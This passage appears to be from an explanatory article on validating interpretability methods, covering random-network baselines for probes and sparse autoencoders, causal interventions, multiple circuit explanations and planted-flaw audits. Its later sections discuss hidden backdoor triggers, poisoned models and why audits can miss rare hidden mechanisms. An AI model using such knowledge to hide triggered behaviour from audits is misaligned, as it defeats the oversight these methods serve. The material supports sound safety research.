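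Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect a word like "terrible" after several of them. A third experiment separated the input from the computation by keeping the trained token embeddings of Pythia 160M and randomising only the layers above. Probes then predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned some geography beyond what its embeddings contain. But anyone who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed to the layers information that was mostly in the embeddings. Control tasks check for a different problem, that the probe itself has memorised the labels.

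Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of features, then used each label to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. Features from the random copies scored lower in the smallest models, but in the largest, the scores for trained and random models overlapped.

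The random models' features were easy to label because many responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "Fest". When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the label scores fell almost to chance, so the labels had depended on each token having a consistent vector. A simple measure of how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens did distinguish the models, rising in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones. SAEs can therefore find learned concepts, but a high average label score doesn't show that they have.

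*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small, but these SAEs were only partly random. One version required each feature's direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. That still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, so the SAE can learn a good deal. Other versions froze either the encoder or the decoder and trained the other. The comparison is better evidence against the four measures than against SAEs.

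### Causal tests on random networks

Researchers often use interventions to avoid these problems, but interventions can fail the same test. In one common approach, a researcher proposes an algorithm and trains a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then copies the value of one variable from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and checks whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

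In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried maps of different complexity. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With a flexible nonlinear map, a random network reached over 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Another task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben met for lunch, and Ben gave the book to". Random language models of every size tested reached 100% accuracy, including the two smallest, which never learn this task even with full training.

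A flexible map can do this by learning which activations make the random layers above it produce the required answer, and then writing them in. Sutter and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, there is a map that matches the two. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn this map from limited data, but the experiments show that researchers sometimes can.

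Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test much more informative, but it requires assuming that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly, which may be wrong. Researchers face the same dilemma with probes and have not resolved it in either case.

### Several explanations for one network

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search completely. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

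Researchers found 85 circuits, each of which gave every correct answer on its own. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, or 45,543 descriptions in total.

The number is so large partly because a single neuron can be interpreted as several different gates. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only activations above 1.5 count. The later neurons rule out some of these interpretations but usually not all.

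The researchers also used the reverse method, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where interventions had exactly the predicted effects. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the reverse method.

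XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so many explanations can fit by chance. When the network had to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. A large language model has far more tasks per neuron, which may reduce the number further. But the team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

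*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smaller example that shows how better tests can help. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Parts A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. There are three candidate circuits:

| Test | Network's output | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
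| $X = 0$, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the first two tests. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small and both are incomplete. The interventions in the last two rows rule out both, leaving only the correct circuit. These interventions were easy to choose because we already knew about both parts. In a large network, most of the difficulty is in finding the right interventions.

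Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that it doesn't matter if several explanations fit, because an explanation only has to be useful for predicting or controlling the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

This is a good reply as long as the explanations make the same predictions about everything the user cares about. "A alone" and "B alone" make the same predictions for every ordinary input, but different ones about what happens if someone removes A to stop a harmful behaviour. An engineer who believed "A alone" would expect the behaviour to stop, but it would continue. Until someone finds a test that distinguishes the explanations, researchers should report all of them, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

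### Interventions that wake a dormant pathway

An intervention can also create the effect it seems to reveal. This can happen when researchers set a neuron to zero and, less obviously, when they patch a direction.

Suppose a network judges reviews using three activations. The first, $c$, is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The second, $u$, is a copy of $c$ that no later layer reads. The third, $d$, is always 0 on real reviews, although later layers do read it. The output is $2c + 4d$. A researcher copies different parts of the activation from a positive review into the run on a negative one:

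| Run | $c$ | $u$ | $d$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Negative review | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Negative, with $u$ copied | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Negative, with $d$ copied | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Negative, with the diagonal of $u$ and $d$ copied | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal is the direction halfway between the $u$ and $d$ axes. Positive and negative reviews differ along it because of $u$, and a change along it also changes $d$. The network uses $c$, but copying the value along the diagonal from the positive review still gives exactly that review's output, because the patch activates a pathway that no real review activates. The result therefore looks like perfect evidence that the network stores its verdict along the diagonal, even though it doesn't.

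Two checks can catch this mistake. The first is to patch $u$ and $d$ separately. This has no effect, which is suspicious if their combination is supposed to carry the verdict. The second is to check whether the patched state occurs in ordinary runs. In this case, $u$ is never 0 while $d$ is 1.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this risk. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent a network's mechanism. Defenders of one patching method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. Both sides can be right, since the diagonal does control the output. A dormant pathway could even be the more important discovery for safety. In this example, $d$ is 0 on every review anyone has tried, but a hidden trigger could set it to 1.

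### Six checks

Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as the third step of reverse engineering, after splitting a network into parts and describing what the parts do. If an explanation fails, either of the earlier steps could be at fault. Each of these checks catches a different mistake:

| Check | Mistake it can catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random-network baseline | Crediting training with structure already in the input | Much of the information about where places are was in Pythia's token embeddings |
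| Simple rival | Crediting a complex method with an easy result | Comparing the logits of two replies detected hidden lies about as well as a powerful probe |
| Held-out prediction | Fitting only the examples at hand | A probe for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 0.4% on a different collection |
| Intervention with a predicted effect | Finding information that the model does not use | Swapping Texas for California should give "Sacramento", and it did |
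| Planted ground truth | Accepting plausible features that are wrong | SAEs merged features that researchers had invented and knew to be separate |
| Amount left unexplained | Mistaking a part for the whole | With activations rebuilt by an SAE, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute |

Passing one check does not establish that an explanation is true. The nonlinear maps correctly predicted the effects of interventions on held-out examples, and only the test on random networks revealed the problem. An intervention is more convincing when it tests a specific prediction. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento".

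Most of these checks need few resources. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can shuffle labels, rotate activations or randomise a single block of a large model without retraining it. Planted ground truth needs more, because researchers must first build a system whose correct explanation is known.

### Tests with a planted answer

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* planted 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs were set to the correct number of features and the correct average number active, which nobody knows for a real model. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

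In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. This bias is worrying for safety work because a feature for an unusual kind of deception would presumably be rare.

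The test may be harsher than conditions in real models. Superposition theory gives a rough limit of $d/\log n$, so 100 dimensions can support about 12 active features out of 3,200, and this test used 20. But TopK's near-perfect score in the first version shows that the directions were recoverable, so the limit doesn't explain the other types' lower scores in that version.

In an audit, researchers plant a flaw in a whole model and test whether it can be found. When GPT-6 Astra looked for poisoned language models by reading their weights, its best score was 10 out of 10. In a harder test using add-ons, it usually picked the malicious one but never found the trigger word, so these success rates are for detecting a flaw, not explaining it.

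A perfect score on a few trials still leaves room for doubt, because an auditor who succeeds 74% of the time would get 10 out of 10 about once in 20 tries. These auditors also knew that exactly one model in each pair was bad, which nobody knows in a real audit. Researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and these may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

### Why absence is hard to prove

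A researcher who finds part A in the two-part network can confirm that A alone gives the right answer on every input, but this provides no evidence about whether B exists. Removing A would reveal B, because the behaviour would continue. But if B responded only to a secret phrase, removing A would stop the behaviour on every ordinary prompt, and the researcher would reasonably but wrongly conclude that A was the only mechanism.

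Even a large number of random tests can miss a rare mechanism. If a second mechanism acts on one prompt in a million, a million random prompts have a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about three million to reduce that chance to 5%. A trigger made of three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of $10^{15}$ possibilities, so random prompts would almost certainly never contain it. Average measures don't solve this problem, because an explanation could account for 99.9% of a model's behaviour on ordinary text and leave out the one behaviour that matters.

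Formal verification can rule out exceptions across a whole region of inputs, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits in image networks, but it guarantees nothing outside that region.

A search that finds no flaws is evidence that a model has none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds flaws that exist. Suppose 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden behaviour, and the audit detects 70% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to about 3%. If the audit detects only 20% of such behaviours, the probability falls to about 8%. Researchers can measure the detection rate on flaws they plant, but they have to assume that the same rate applies to flaws nobody planted.
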